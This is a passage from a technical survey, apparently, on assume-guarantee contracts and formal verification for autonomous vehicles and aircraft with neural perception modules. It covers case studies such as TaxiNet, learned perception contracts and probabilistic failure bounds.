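In a case study from the 2023 paper, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk that may contain a pedestrian, another object or nothing. Incer and colleagues took the quotient of a system contract by a controller contract to find what the object detector must guarantee. The system contract required correct behaviour toward a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), for distances d from 1 to 10. The controller contract gave a lower bound on that probability as a linear function of the detector's true positive rate, the share of pedestrians it recognises as pedestrians. The controller contract applied only when that rate was at least 60%.

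The quotient requires the detector to recognise at least a fraction 1.02 − 0.063d of pedestrians, and never less than 60%. That is about 96% at d = 1 and about 71% at d = 5. A test team could check these rates directly, though the numbers are only illustrative. The system contract requires correct behaviour barely half the time at d = 5 and requires nothing at d = 10. The controller's bound also comes from calculations at sampled detection rates and applies only within the range of those rates.

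The paper's other case studies were about robots moving on a grid, an engineered bacterial cell and a digital filter. For the cell, the researchers composed each of 13 candidate sensors with the rest of the design, and Pacti rejected some because their output couldn't meet the next component's assumption. For the filter, composition gave a maximum error of 0.769, while trying every input gave 0.688, about a tenth less. Composition can be pessimistic like this because each contract allows for its component's worst case, and the worst cases may never occur together. The braking sum has the same bias, because it adds the largest estimation error to the longest wait for a frame and the slowest permitted brakes.

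Rouquette and colleagues used Pacti to combine contracts for a small spacecraft approaching an asteroid. They wrote contracts for each task, such as charging the battery or sending data to Earth, with separate contracts for power, data and navigation, and composed the tasks in sequence. For a five-step sequence that began with sending data, Pacti computed that the battery must start with enough energy to cover the most that first step could use. The engineers had not written this assumption for that step.

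They then combined 200 versions of the sequence with 100 sets of operating requirements and asked which of the 20,000 pairs were feasible:

| Sequence | Time to generate the sequences | Time to check all pairs | Feasible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 16.3 s | 3 min 9.6 s | 401 |
| 20 steps | 97.8 s | 4 min 11 s | 244 |

These times are for a workstation with a 16-core processor. When the sequence was four times as long, generating it took six times as long, but checking it took only about a third longer. This is far from the exponential growth that makes exhaustive checking impractical. The result covers only problems in which each step connects just to the next, so it doesn't show how Pacti would perform on a design with many feedback loops. Pacti's computed ranges for the battery's charge differed sharply between feasible schedules, and the researchers suggest simulating such schedules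 to understand the differences.

### What the tools don't check

These calculations don't examine real components. Pacti can derive 20τ + s ≤ 45 for the brakes, but someone still has to measure τ and s on a test track and test whether a network achieves the detection rates in the crosswalk study. Incer and colleagues write that checking whether a component satisfies its contract is "notably absent" from their implementation. Vin and colleagues make the same point about OCRA and Pacti for systems with learned components in realistic environments. Their tool, ScenicProver, combines contracts with Pacti's operators but gathers evidence for each one separately, through the mix of proof, testing and sensor makers' specifications described earlier.

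## Can a computer work out the assumptions?

The basic rule leaves the engineer to find the assumption A. If the components have finitely many states, a program can derive it instead.

### The weakest assumption

In the braking example, a perception error bound of 3 m was enough for the proof but stricter than necessary, since 4.6 m would also have worked. The weakest assumption is the loosest condition that still works. For a component M and a safety property P, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu define it as the assumption A_w for which, whatever the environment E:

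> M ∥ E has the property P exactly when E satisfies A_w

A_w therefore excludes exactly the environments in which M would violate P. If M2 violates A_w, the connected system violates P. A hand-written assumption may be too strict, so M2 can violate it even when the connected system satisfies P. Every finite-state component has a weakest assumption, and it depends only on M and P, so an engineer can compute it before anyone has built M2.

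### Learning the assumption from counterexamples

In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (2003), Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu automated the search with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown set of sequences, in this case the sequences of actions that A_w allows. It needs correct answers to two kinds of question. The first, called a membership query, is whether a particular sequence belongs to the set. The second, called a conjecture, is whether a proposed automaton (a finite diagram of states and permitted actions) describes the whole set correctly. If it doesn't, the answer must include a sequence on which it is wrong.

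A model checker can answer both kinds of question:

1. For a membership query, the model checker runs M1 on the sequence. If M1 cannot violate P, the sequence belongs in the assumption.
2. Once L* has enough answers to conjecture an automaton A, the model checker tests ⟨A, M1, P⟩. If this fails, A is too loose, and L* uses the counterexample to tighten it.
3. If ⟨A, M1, P⟩ holds, the model checker tests ⟨true, M2, A⟩. If this also holds, the basic rule proves P for the whole system.
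4. If M2 breaks A, the model checker runs the offending trace on M1. If M1 then violates P, the system has a real error. Otherwise A was too strict, and L* loosens it to admit the trace.

The paper illustrates this with two components that pass messages along. M1 accepts a message from outside, sends it to M2 and waits for an acknowledgement. M2 delivers the message and then acknowledges it. The property requires acceptances and deliveries to alternate, starting with an acceptance. The first conjecture let M2 acknowledge at any time but never deliver. The model checker found a violation in which M1 accepts a message, sends it, gets an acknowledgement and accepts another before M2 has delivered anything. The second conjecture ruled out an acknowledgement between a send and its delivery. Both premises then held, with an assumption of only two states.

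Cobleigh and colleagues then replaced M2 with a version that could take several messages before delivering one. This version could produce the trace "send, send, deliver", which violated the second conjecture. The trace is harmless because M1 never sends twice in a row, so L* loosened the assumption. After two more rounds it reached the weakest assumption, and the proof succeeded.

The procedure terminates for finite-state components. If the smallest automaton for A_w has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures. The search often ends before reaching A_w because a stricter assumption is enough to decide whether the property holds.

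The researchers also tried the method on the software that executes plans on K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. They checked the order in which two components read and cleared a shared variable, and the method found a real violation on its fourth conjecture. Its largest check explored 464 states, while checking the two components together explored 3,630. But the method took 8.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for checking them together, because the model checker had to run again for every query and conjecture. The researchers argued that the memory saved would matter more than the time lost.

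### Building the assumption backwards from the error

An older method, from 2002, constructs A_w without guessing. It first connects M1 to an automaton that enters an error state whenever P fails. It then works backwards, marking as an error every state from which M1 can reach an error state through steps the environment cannot prevent.

In the message example, suppose M2 has acknowledged a message that it has not delivered. M1 can now accept another message from outside, which violates P, and M2 cannot stop it. The algorithm therefore marks this state as an error and forbids the acknowledgement that leads to it.

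The algorithm then forbids any sequence of visible actions that can lead M1 to an error state, even if the same sequence can also lead it to other states. It permits all sequences that M1 can never perform, since they cannot lead to an error. Deleting the error states leaves A_w.

This construction doesn't need M2, whereas the learning method uses M2 to decide when to stop. However, the construction gives no result if the computer runs out of memory partway through. Cobleigh and colleagues point out that L* would at least leave its latest conjecture, which gives an engineer some idea of what M1 requires.

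### Does it save any work?

In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke tested whether automated assume-guarantee reasoning could verify larger systems than an ordinary whole-system check. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. For a set of systems and properties, they considered every way of dividing the components into two groups, then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than the whole-system check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The authors called the results discouraging. Because they had considered every two-way division, a poor choice of M1 and M2 is unlikely to explain the outcome.

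*Learning to divide and conquer* (2008), by Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and other developers of the learning method, was more optimistic. It claimed that the method could scale significantly better than whole-system checking if the assumption mentioned fewer actions. In this approach, called alphabet refinement, the learner starts with a few of the actions that M1 and M2 share and adds others only when a false counterexample shows that they matter. One earlier case study had reported a tenfold improvement over whole-system checking with a reduced set of actions. The two sets of findings are compatible because a case study can show that the method sometimes outperforms whole-system checking, while the 2008 evaluation measured how often it does.

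*Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Abd Elkader, 2016) later reduced the size of the assumptions by automating a circular rule like McMillan's, in which each component relies only on the other's past behaviour. The rule uses two assumptions, g1 about M1 and g2 about M2, which together must imply P. g2 only has to allow what M2 does when connected to M1, so it can be much smaller than A in the basic rule, which must allow everything M2 could do in any surroundings.

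The two assumptions depend on each other, so the algorithm has to find them together. Suppose M1 can perform an action that g1 forbids after a history that g2 allows. The algorithm can either remove the history from g2 or add the action to g1, and it records these two options as a logical constraint. A SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values satisfying a formula, then looks for the smallest pair of assumptions that meets all the constraints so far. In every example the two assumptions together had fewer states than the single one from the L* method, and on larger examples the new method was significantly faster. These comparisons with the L* method do not test the 2008 finding about whole-system checks.

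### Programs with unbounded data

Control software uses numbers, and a program with unbounded variables can have infinitely many states. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu's 2013 framework replaces the numbers with a finite list of true-or-false conditions, such as "the distance is below 50 m". It builds two simplified versions of each component. One includes everything the component might do and possibly some extra behaviour, and the other includes only behaviour the component certainly has. A safety property proved on the larger version holds for the real component, and an error found in the smaller version is a real error. If neither version settles the question, the method adds more conditions and continues.

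The method in *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) also changes M2 when the proof fails. In the paper's password example, M2 reads a password of at least four digits and sends it to M1, which doubles it. The property forbids overflow, but doubling a password of 2^63 gives 2^64, which is too large for the variable. The tool infers that the password must be below 2^63, adds this condition to M2 and tries the proof again. The paper's examples were models of communication protocols, and most needed two to five rounds. For such programs, the weakest assumption may be impossible to express as a finite automaton. The method still terminates if the original program satisfies the property, but it may not terminate if the program needs repair.

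### TaxiNet: leaving the network out

For a driving pipeline, a slow derivation of A may still be worthwhile, because checking the whole system is infeasible. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the backward construction to the taxiing aircraft described earlier. Its 24-layer perception network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. The controller uses these estimates to steer left, steer right or go straight. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, which keeps it on the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line.

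M1 consists of the controller and a simplified model of the aircraft's movement. In the coarsest version, the position and the heading each fall into one of three bands. The aircraft counts as near the centre if it is within 2.7 m of the line, and as roughly straight if its heading is within about 11.7°. The researchers first assumed perfect perception and found no errors. They then removed the network and allowed the estimates to take any value.

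The construction had to change because the network reads the aircraft's true position but cannot alter it, so an assumption about the network may restrict its estimates but not the positions. The algorithm therefore also propagates errors backwards through changes of position until it reaches an estimate that could have prevented them.

The controller's rules show what the result means:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading: left | Roughly straight | Right |
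|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | Steer right | Steer right | Go straight |
| Near centre | Steer right | Go straight | Steer left |
| Right of centre | Go straight | Steer left | Steer left |

Suppose the aircraft is really to the right of centre and pointing right. It has to steer left, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and steering right would turn it too far. The network must therefore give one of the three estimates that produce a left command. The algorithm derives this as a local specification, which is a condition on a single image. If the true offset is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right and the true heading is between 11.66° and 35° to the right, the estimate must fall in one of those three cells.

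The specification allows large errors as long as they don't occur together. If the aircraft is 5 m to the right and pointing 20° to the right, the network is allowed to report an offset of zero with the correct heading, or a heading of zero with the correct offset. If it reports zero for both, the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A single limit on the error, like the 3 m bound in the braking example, cannot express this condition.

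Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that if the camera and network meet all the local specifications, they also meet the weakest assumption, so the aircraft in the model stays safe. They did not prove that TaxiNet meets the specifications. Testers can check the specifications on individual labelled images, without needing video sequences. The study's industrial partner was using them to help define requirements for the network.

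The researchers also derived an assumption that mentions only the estimates, because an aircraft in operation doesn't know its true position. They repeated this with more position bands, keeping three bands for the heading:

| Position bands | States in M1 | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

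These times are for a MacBook Air. The assumption grows in proportion to the number of bands, which keeps it small enough to check during operation. The time to compute it grows much faster. Between the last two rows, the model becomes about four times as large, but the computation takes 28 times as long. The study did not test finer heading bands. It also left for future work systems with several networks, such as one for a camera and one for lidar, where the assumption would have to be split between them.

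### What happens when the assumption becomes a monitor

The researchers tested the estimates-only assumption as a run-time monitor, which aborts the operation when the estimates violate it. They used PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities, and replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates. The rates came from running the network on 11,108 images from the industrial partner.

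The network was much less accurate away from the centre line. It placed the aircraft in the correct band 96% of the time when the aircraft was near the centre, 60% when it was to the right and 32% when it was to the left. It reported the remaining left-side cases as near the centre. When the aircraft was pointing right, the network identified the heading correctly 52% of the time.

The local specification is easier for the network to meet than a requirement to get both bands correct. When the aircraft is to the right and pointing right, the network gets both bands correct about 31% of the time, but it gives one of the three safe estimates about 74% of the time. The monitor aborts in the remaining 26% of cases.

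PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never violated either safety property. It also computed the probability that the estimates would break the assumption within a run of a given length. For both versions of the network, this probability tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate version.

In any system with a steady chance of failure, longer runs are more likely to fail. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the assumption, a run of 1,000 steps would have about a 10% chance of breaking it, and a run of 10,000 steps about 63%. The developers therefore need to know how often the monitor will abort and whether the operation can tolerate it. TaxiNet's rates are far higher than 1 in 10,000. With the published table, the monitor would abort about 8% of runs within the first two steps, usually because the network reports that a straight-pointing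 aircraft points left and the controller then steers it to the right. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait for a pilot, but a car on a motorway would need some other safe response.

Within the model, none of these aborts is a false alarm, because the assumption is the weakest one. Each abort prevents a command that would have taken the aircraft off the taxiway or turned it too far. Without the monitor, the modelled aircraft would eventually do one or the other.

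The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft's movement. In that model every command has exactly one result, so the monitor can work out the true position from the starting point and the estimates alone. The seven states of the smallest assumption correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could push the aircraft into a different band, and the monitor would then check the estimates against the wrong position.

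## What can a contract say about a neural perception module?

TaxiNet was a convenient case because the network outputs two numbers and the aircraft follows one straight line. Driving networks have broader tasks, such as detecting every pedestrian, and an engineer must find a precise property to guarantee before writing a contract for one.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" has no formula

A specification for ordinary software relates a program's output to its input. A sorting routine must return the items it received in increasing order, and a verifier needs only the two lists to check this. A perception network's input is an array of pixels, so specifying "if the image contains a pedestrian, report one" would require a formula that separates all images containing pedestrians from all other images. That formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the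 network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, called writing such specifications "hard, perhaps even impossible".

The right answer also depends on what is in the street, and the image the network receives doesn't fully determine that. A van with a pedestrian behind it and the same van with nobody behind it can produce identical images, so no function of the image is correct in both cases.

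Retraining adds another difficulty, because the network's behaviour changes with each new batch of data. Seshia and colleagues concluded that engineers must either account for future changes in the network or reverify it as it changes.

### What a robustness proof establishes

Verifiers for neural networks do prove things about images. According to *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), existing work used only one kind of specification, robustness around labelled reference images. For a network N that estimates distance, robustness at an image x₀ means:

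> for every image x within ε of x₀: |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ δ

Here ε limits how far the pixels may change and δ limits how far the estimate may move. For a classifier, the label must stay the same. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) extends the idea from small pixel changes to other variations of a single image.

The planner in the braking example needs the estimate to be within 3 m of the true distance on every image the camera may take. Robustness doesn't guarantee this because it only compares one output with another. A network that outputs 40 m for every image is perfectly robust. Suppose a verifier has proved a network robust, but the network always overestimates the distance by 7 m. When the obstacle is 45 m away, the estimate is 52 m and the planner does not brake. One frame later the obstacle is 43 m away, the estimate is 50 m, and the car brakes. It needs 43.3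 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

If a tester has measured the true distance for an image x₀, robustness gives an error bound for nearby images, because a slight change in the pixels doesn't move the obstacle. If the estimate is 1 m off at x₀, it is at most 1 m + δ off for all images within ε. But when the car moves forward a metre, most of the pixels change, and the new image is usually more than ε from x₀. The bound therefore applies only to small neighbourhoods around the labelled images, not to the images between them.

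Better verifiers don't remove this limit. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* applies assume-guarantee reasoning inside a single network so that verifiers can handle larger networks, but the verifiers still need a property to check.

Some researchers have built substitutes for the missing specification. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposes using a simulator, which records where it has placed each pedestrian. *Generate and Verify* (2020) connects the perception network to a decoder, a function that turns a description of a scene into an image. A verifier can then check a whole range of scenes at once, because the mathematical model includes both the true position and the image. The result covers only images that the decoder can produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network to represent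 a concept such as a traffic sign, so the specification is only as accurate as that network.

### Putting the camera inside the component

A contract doesn't have to mention pixels. If the engineer treats the camera and the network as one component, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for TaxiNet, the input is the true state of the world and the output is the estimate. The image becomes an internal signal. In the usual notation, o(x, e) is the estimate that the component produces in state x under environmental conditions e, such as the angle of the sun. The contract is a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates for each state:

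> o(x, e) is in M(x), for every state x and every condition e that the contract covers

The 3 m bound is the case in which M(x) contains every distance from x − 3 to x + 3. A planner can use this bound directly. The contract refers to the true distance, which neither the network nor the car has access to, but this is harmless in a specification. A simulator has access to the true state, so Vin and colleagues let the formulas in their contracts refer to the actual positions of objects.

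The drawback is that nobody has an equation for o, because this component includes the weather, the lens and the paint on the road. Engineers can only run it and record its output.

### Specifying only the whole car

Seshia and colleagues argued that engineers should specify the whole system, or a part of it large enough to have a precise specification, instead of the network alone. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state exactly and doesn't mention the network. For testing the network, an approximate "likely specification" inferred from its behaviour could be enough.

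If engineers verified only the whole car, they would again face a network too large to analyse. Seshia (2017), in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, a talk on machines that combine software with physical parts, described a way to divide the work without a contract for the network. In the talk's example, an emergency braking system, a search program looks for failures twice, first assuming that the object classifier is always right and then that it is always wrong. The classifier matters only in conditions where the two results differ.

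In the braking example, a crate that falls 30 m ahead causes a collision whether or not the classifier recognises it, so a better network would not help. An obstacle in the next lane is harmless either way. An obstacle 60 m ahead in the car's own lane causes a collision only if the classifier misses it. A second program then searches images of conditions where the outcome depends on the classifier, varying the brightness and the position of the car in front. Seshia showed images that Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, had misclassified, including one error that was probably harmless and another that was a real hazard. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2019) published the method in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, with an emergency braking model as the test case.

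This derives a requirement for the network ("be right in these conditions") from the requirement for the car. But both programs search for failures, and finding none does not prove there are none. The two extreme cases may also miss dangerous conditions, because a controller might cope with a classifier that is always right and with one that is always wrong, yet fail when the classifier's answer flickers from frame to frame.

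### Deriving the contract from the controller

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, also start from the whole system, but they end with an explicit contract for perception. They begin with a controller that is provably safe when its estimates are perfect. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. A perception contract is then a condition PC(p, q) on a true value p and an estimate q, such that:

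> if the invariant holds, the true value is p, and PC(p, q) is true, then the invariant still holds after the controller acts on q

The braking example shows how this differs from a fixed error bound. One possible invariant is that the car is either braking in time or still at least 43.3 m from the obstacle. The car moves only 2 m before the next frame, so any estimate is acceptable while the obstacle is more than about 45.4 m away. Once the obstacle is nearer than that, the estimate must be 50 m or less. This requirement on the network is much weaker than requiring every estimate to be within 3 m of the true distance.

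Astorga and colleagues proved that the real system is safe if the invariant guarantees safety under perfect perception, the mathematical model includes everything the real vehicle can do, and the camera and network satisfy the contract in every state the system reaches. They proved this by induction over time steps, as in the proof for circular reasoning.

The weakest possible contract contains every pair (p, q) that preserves the invariant, but it may be too complicated to write in a usable logic. The researchers therefore look for a simpler contract that still includes the network's observed good behaviour:

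1. They run the network on images for which they know the true values, and a constraint solver labels each pair of true value and estimate according to whether it preserves the invariant.
2. A learning program fits a decision tree, a series of threshold tests, that separates the good pairs from the bad ones. The tree is the candidate contract.
3. The solver searches for any pair that the candidate permits but that would break the invariant.
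4. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair to the bad examples and fits a new tree. Otherwise the candidate becomes the contract.

The third step covers all possible pairs, including those that no image has produced. However, the solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples. When it returned only false ones, the researchers accepted the contract and acknowledged that "technically, we have not proven the contract to be safe".

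### Results for a lane-tracking car and a crop robot

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated electric car that follows a lane at 2.8 m/s. A network called LaneNet detects the lane lines, and the software uses them to estimate the car's offset d from the centre in metres and its heading error ψ in radians. The invariant limits V = √(d² + ψ²), which measures how far the car is from driving straight along the centre. In the strict version, V may never increase. This is impractical near the centre, where a tiny estimation error can place the car on the wrong side of the line and make it steer slightly away. The relaxed version lets V rise to 1 but forbids any increase above that. A car that starts within 1.2 m of the centre and 15° of the lane direction has V of at most 1.23, so the relaxed version keeps its offset within 1.23 m in a lane that extends 2 m to each side.

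The first test covered the car's positions and headings, divided into 40 regions with a separate search for a contract in each. It used 24,144 simulated images from three types of road, by day and at dawn. The second test used 7,733 images for an agricultural robot that drives between rows of corn 0.76 m apart. A region was "safe" if every sampled estimate preserved the invariant and "mixed" if some did not. Some contracts could use only the error, which is the difference between the estimate and the truth, while others could use the true and estimated values separately.

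| Vehicle and invariant | Error only: safe regions solved | Error only: mixed regions solved | Both values: safe regions solved | Both values: mixed regions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, strict | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Car, relaxed | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Car, relaxed, 2.5–3.0 m/s | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Crop robot, relaxed | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

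In the crop robot's mixed regions, limits on the error alone were often not enough. TaxiNet was similar, because the acceptable error depended on the aircraft's position. The car's results are less clear, since the simpler contracts sometimes did better.

One contract covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing back toward it. If the offset and heading errors add up to less than 0.163, the contract only requires that the heading error not steer the car away from the centre by more than about 7.6°. It sets no limit on errors that make the car steer harder toward the centre, because the steering angle has a maximum. Astorga and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such contracts by hand. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, an earlier paper from the same group by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, used simple shapes such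 as spheres to bound the errors. That method took about 5 seconds per region instead of about 95, but in mixed regions it captured only half of the acceptable estimates on average.

The researchers then ran 800 new simulations of the car and compared each contract's result with a direct check of the invariant. Under the relaxed invariant, the two agreed on 99.9% of the estimates in safe regions and 80% to 89% in mixed ones. These figures measure how well the contracts distinguish good estimates from bad ones, not whether the car is safe. The researchers say it is not safe with its current network. When the car is at the edge of the road and facing outward, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. The network violates its contract in those regions, so the safety theorem doesn't apply there.

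Checking estimates against the contract can also reveal errors that cause no safety violation in a test drive. In one test, LaneNet mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road, so the car did not steer back toward the middle of its lane. The invariant held at low speed, but the same estimate would have broken it at a higher speed. The estimate therefore violated the contract, which allows only estimates that are safe at every speed the model covers.

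### Lyapunov contracts and the conditions for a safe landing

A contract based on an invariant can keep an aircraft inside a corridor without ensuring that it moves toward the correct path. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee of convergence. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state. If V keeps decreasing until the system reaches a target set, the system converges to that set. The contract M gives a set of allowed estimates M(x) for each state x. The perception module's estimate must always be in M(x), and while x is outside the target set, V must decrease whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

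For example, suppose a car's offset x changes at the rate −k·x̂, where x̂ is the estimated offset, k is a positive constant, and M permits estimates within r of the truth. Let V = x²/2. Then V changes at the rate −k·x·x̂, which is at most −k|x|(|x| − r), so V falls whenever |x| is larger than r. A network that is always wrong by r can hold the car at an offset of r, so r determines how close to the centre the car is guaranteed to get.

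To learn the contract, the algorithm samples states and environmental conditions, runs the perception software on each, and fits a curve through the estimates. It then fits a radius around the curve wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. A verification tool checks whether V falls for every estimate within that radius. If V doesn't, the algorithm removes some of the conditions, learns a new contract for the rest and tries again. The conditions that remain form an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

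Li, Ji and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the runway and 120 m up. To stay in the target set, the aircraft had to remain within 3.6 m of its reference path. They varied the ambient light and the sun's angle in a simulator, and the light and the amount of snow in Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. The algorithm found a contract and a set of acceptable conditions for both image sources.

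An earlier study of the same landing task, *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), used contracts that only keep the aircraft within a safe corridor. The algorithm discarded much of the range with very dim or very bright light. It also discarded some conditions with nearly normal light, because glare from the sun hid the runway markings. In dimmer light, the same sun angles helped the system. All 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the rejected conditions failed.

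The proof covers fewer of these landings than the success rate suggests. It assumes that every estimate is within the contract, but the learned contract contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates were outside it, an average of about 14 per landing. The proof doesn't apply to a landing with even one such estimate, so the evidence that the aircraft tolerated these errors comes from the simulations. The 2025 algorithm has the same gap because it also learns a contract that contains only a chosen share of the estimates.

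### Using a contract in reverse

During operation, the car has an estimate and needs a set of possible true states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) trains a model that takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability, and applies it to a quadcopter's vision system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a similar set and makes the controller act on the most dangerous state in it. In the braking example, an estimate of 52 m with a 3 m bound means the obstacle is between 49 m and 55 m away, so the planner would use 49 m and brake.

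The researchers tried this in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had caused safety violations. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and lengthened the corrected trips by 2.8% on average. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the learned sets did not always contain the true state.

### What sampled images can support

For all of these contracts, the evidence about the network comes from a finite set of images. Astorga and colleagues write that nobody can formally prove that a network meets its contract, because no formal specification links images to the true state. They recommend extensive testing with field and synthetic images, including on roads with extra sensors that measure the vehicle's true position. Such tests make the contract more credible in conditions similar to those sampled. The images behind the lane-tracking contracts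 were taken by day and at dawn, so they provide no evidence about night driving. The simulated landing tests cover only the two conditions the researchers varied, and a change in something they held constant, such as the condition of the runway paint, could invalidate the results.

Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes sense only if conditions in operation follow the same distribution as the samples. In June 2026, *Making Embodied AI Reliable* still listed shifts in that distribution as one of the things that can invalidate the assumptions of planning software. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate guarantee for each situation, and a combined guarantee weighted by how often each situation occurs. If a car starts to meet more rain than expected, the engineer can recalculate the combined guarantee, but a situation that nobody listed still has no guarantee.

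Most of these contracts also treat each image separately, while many perception systems combine several frames. Li, Yang and colleagues encountered this problem with a racing drone whose position estimate depends on earlier images, and therefore on its path. They sampled images along the planned route, so their evidence for the contract covers only that route.

Work on contracts for large vision models, which developers train on broad collections of images and reuse for many tasks, is still at the proposal stage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using such models to help draft contracts but not to validate them, and keeping contracts under version control and revising them as the model, the training data and the operating conditions change. Revising contracts matters for smaller networks too, because a retrained network may be more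 accurate on average and still make new errors that the old contract rules out.

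## What follows when contracts hold only with some probability?

The learned contract for the landing aircraft contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. Engineers can still draw conclusions from such figures if they first decide what the percentage refers to, then attach a probability to each contract and carry it through the composition.

### Three meanings of "99%"

"The distance estimate is within 3 m with 99% probability" can mean three things:

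- Per input: 99% of camera frames have an error of at most 3 m.
- Per run: on 99% of runs, every frame has an error of at most 3 m.
- Confidence: a team estimated one of these rates from a sample, using a method that gives a correct bound at least 99% of the time.

A contract with a high per-frame success rate can still fail often. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a contract that holds on 99.99% of frames fails about 3.6 times an hour on average. If the failures were independent, 97% of hour-long runs would contain at least one. Failures may instead come in bursts, for example when low sun hits the lens. If each burst lasted one second, the same failure rate would mean ten bad frames in a row about once every three hours.

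In the worst case of the braking example, one more bad frame is enough to cause a collision. The car should command full braking 45.1 m from the obstacle, and it needs 43.3 m to stop. If it misses that frame, it starts braking at 43.1 m and hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s.

The proof rules require a failure rate per run, because a contract applies to a whole trace. A team that doesn't know how failures cluster would need a failure rate below 1 in 3.6 million frames to guarantee that at most 1% of hour-long runs contain a bad frame.

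The confidence level measures how reliable the estimation method is. A result of "99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence" means that the method overstates the success rate at most once in a thousand uses. Even when the estimate is correct, the car may fail on one run in a hundred.

### Adding up the failures

Suppose the planner's contract holds on 99.9% of runs, the perception contract on 99% and the brake contract on 99.5%. In 1,000 typical runs, the planner's contract fails on 1, the perception contract on 10 and the brake contract on 5. These failures may overlap, so at most 16 runs have a failure. All three contracts hold on the other runs, so the braking proof applies to them. The car stops in time on at least 98.4% of runs.

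In general, if contract i holds with probability pᵢ, then:

> P(all contracts hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

If two contracts hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This is the union bound, which doesn't require independence because adding the failure rates can overcount bad runs but never undercount them. If the three components failed independently, all three contracts would hold on 98.41% of runs. If every planner or brake failure happened on a run where perception also failed, they would all hold on 99%. Assuming independence therefore barely improves on the union bound here. The assumption matters much more when engineers multiply the failure rates of redundant parts.

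The rates can be added only if they all refer to the same population of runs. For example, the rate for a brake contract measured on a dry test track can't be added to the rate for a perception contract measured on city streets in the rain.

A run that violates a contract's assumption still satisfies the contract, so it counts as a success. If the perception contract assumes daylight and 10% of runs are at night, the 98.4% success rate shows only that the guarantee holds on at least 88.4% of all runs.

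### Putting the probability in the contract

A set of acceptable traces cannot express "holds on 99% of runs", for the same reason it cannot express a limit on the mean braking delay. In 2019, Pierluigi Nuzzo and colleagues addressed this with stochastic contracts, whose assumptions and guarantees are formulas about randomly varying signals.

The meaning of such a formula depends on whether the probability applies to each moment or to the whole run. If the gap exceeds 5 m with probability at least 99% at each moment, nearly every long run can still contain a violation. If the probability is at least 99% that the gap exceeds 5 m throughout the run, at most one run in a hundred can contain a violation.

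More recent theories include Hampus and Nyberg's *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (2024) and Blohm and colleagues' *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). According to Vin and colleagues, both extend contract theory in a similar way to their own ScenicProver, but focus on abstract theory rather than on how to gather evidence.

### How ScenicProver combines evidence

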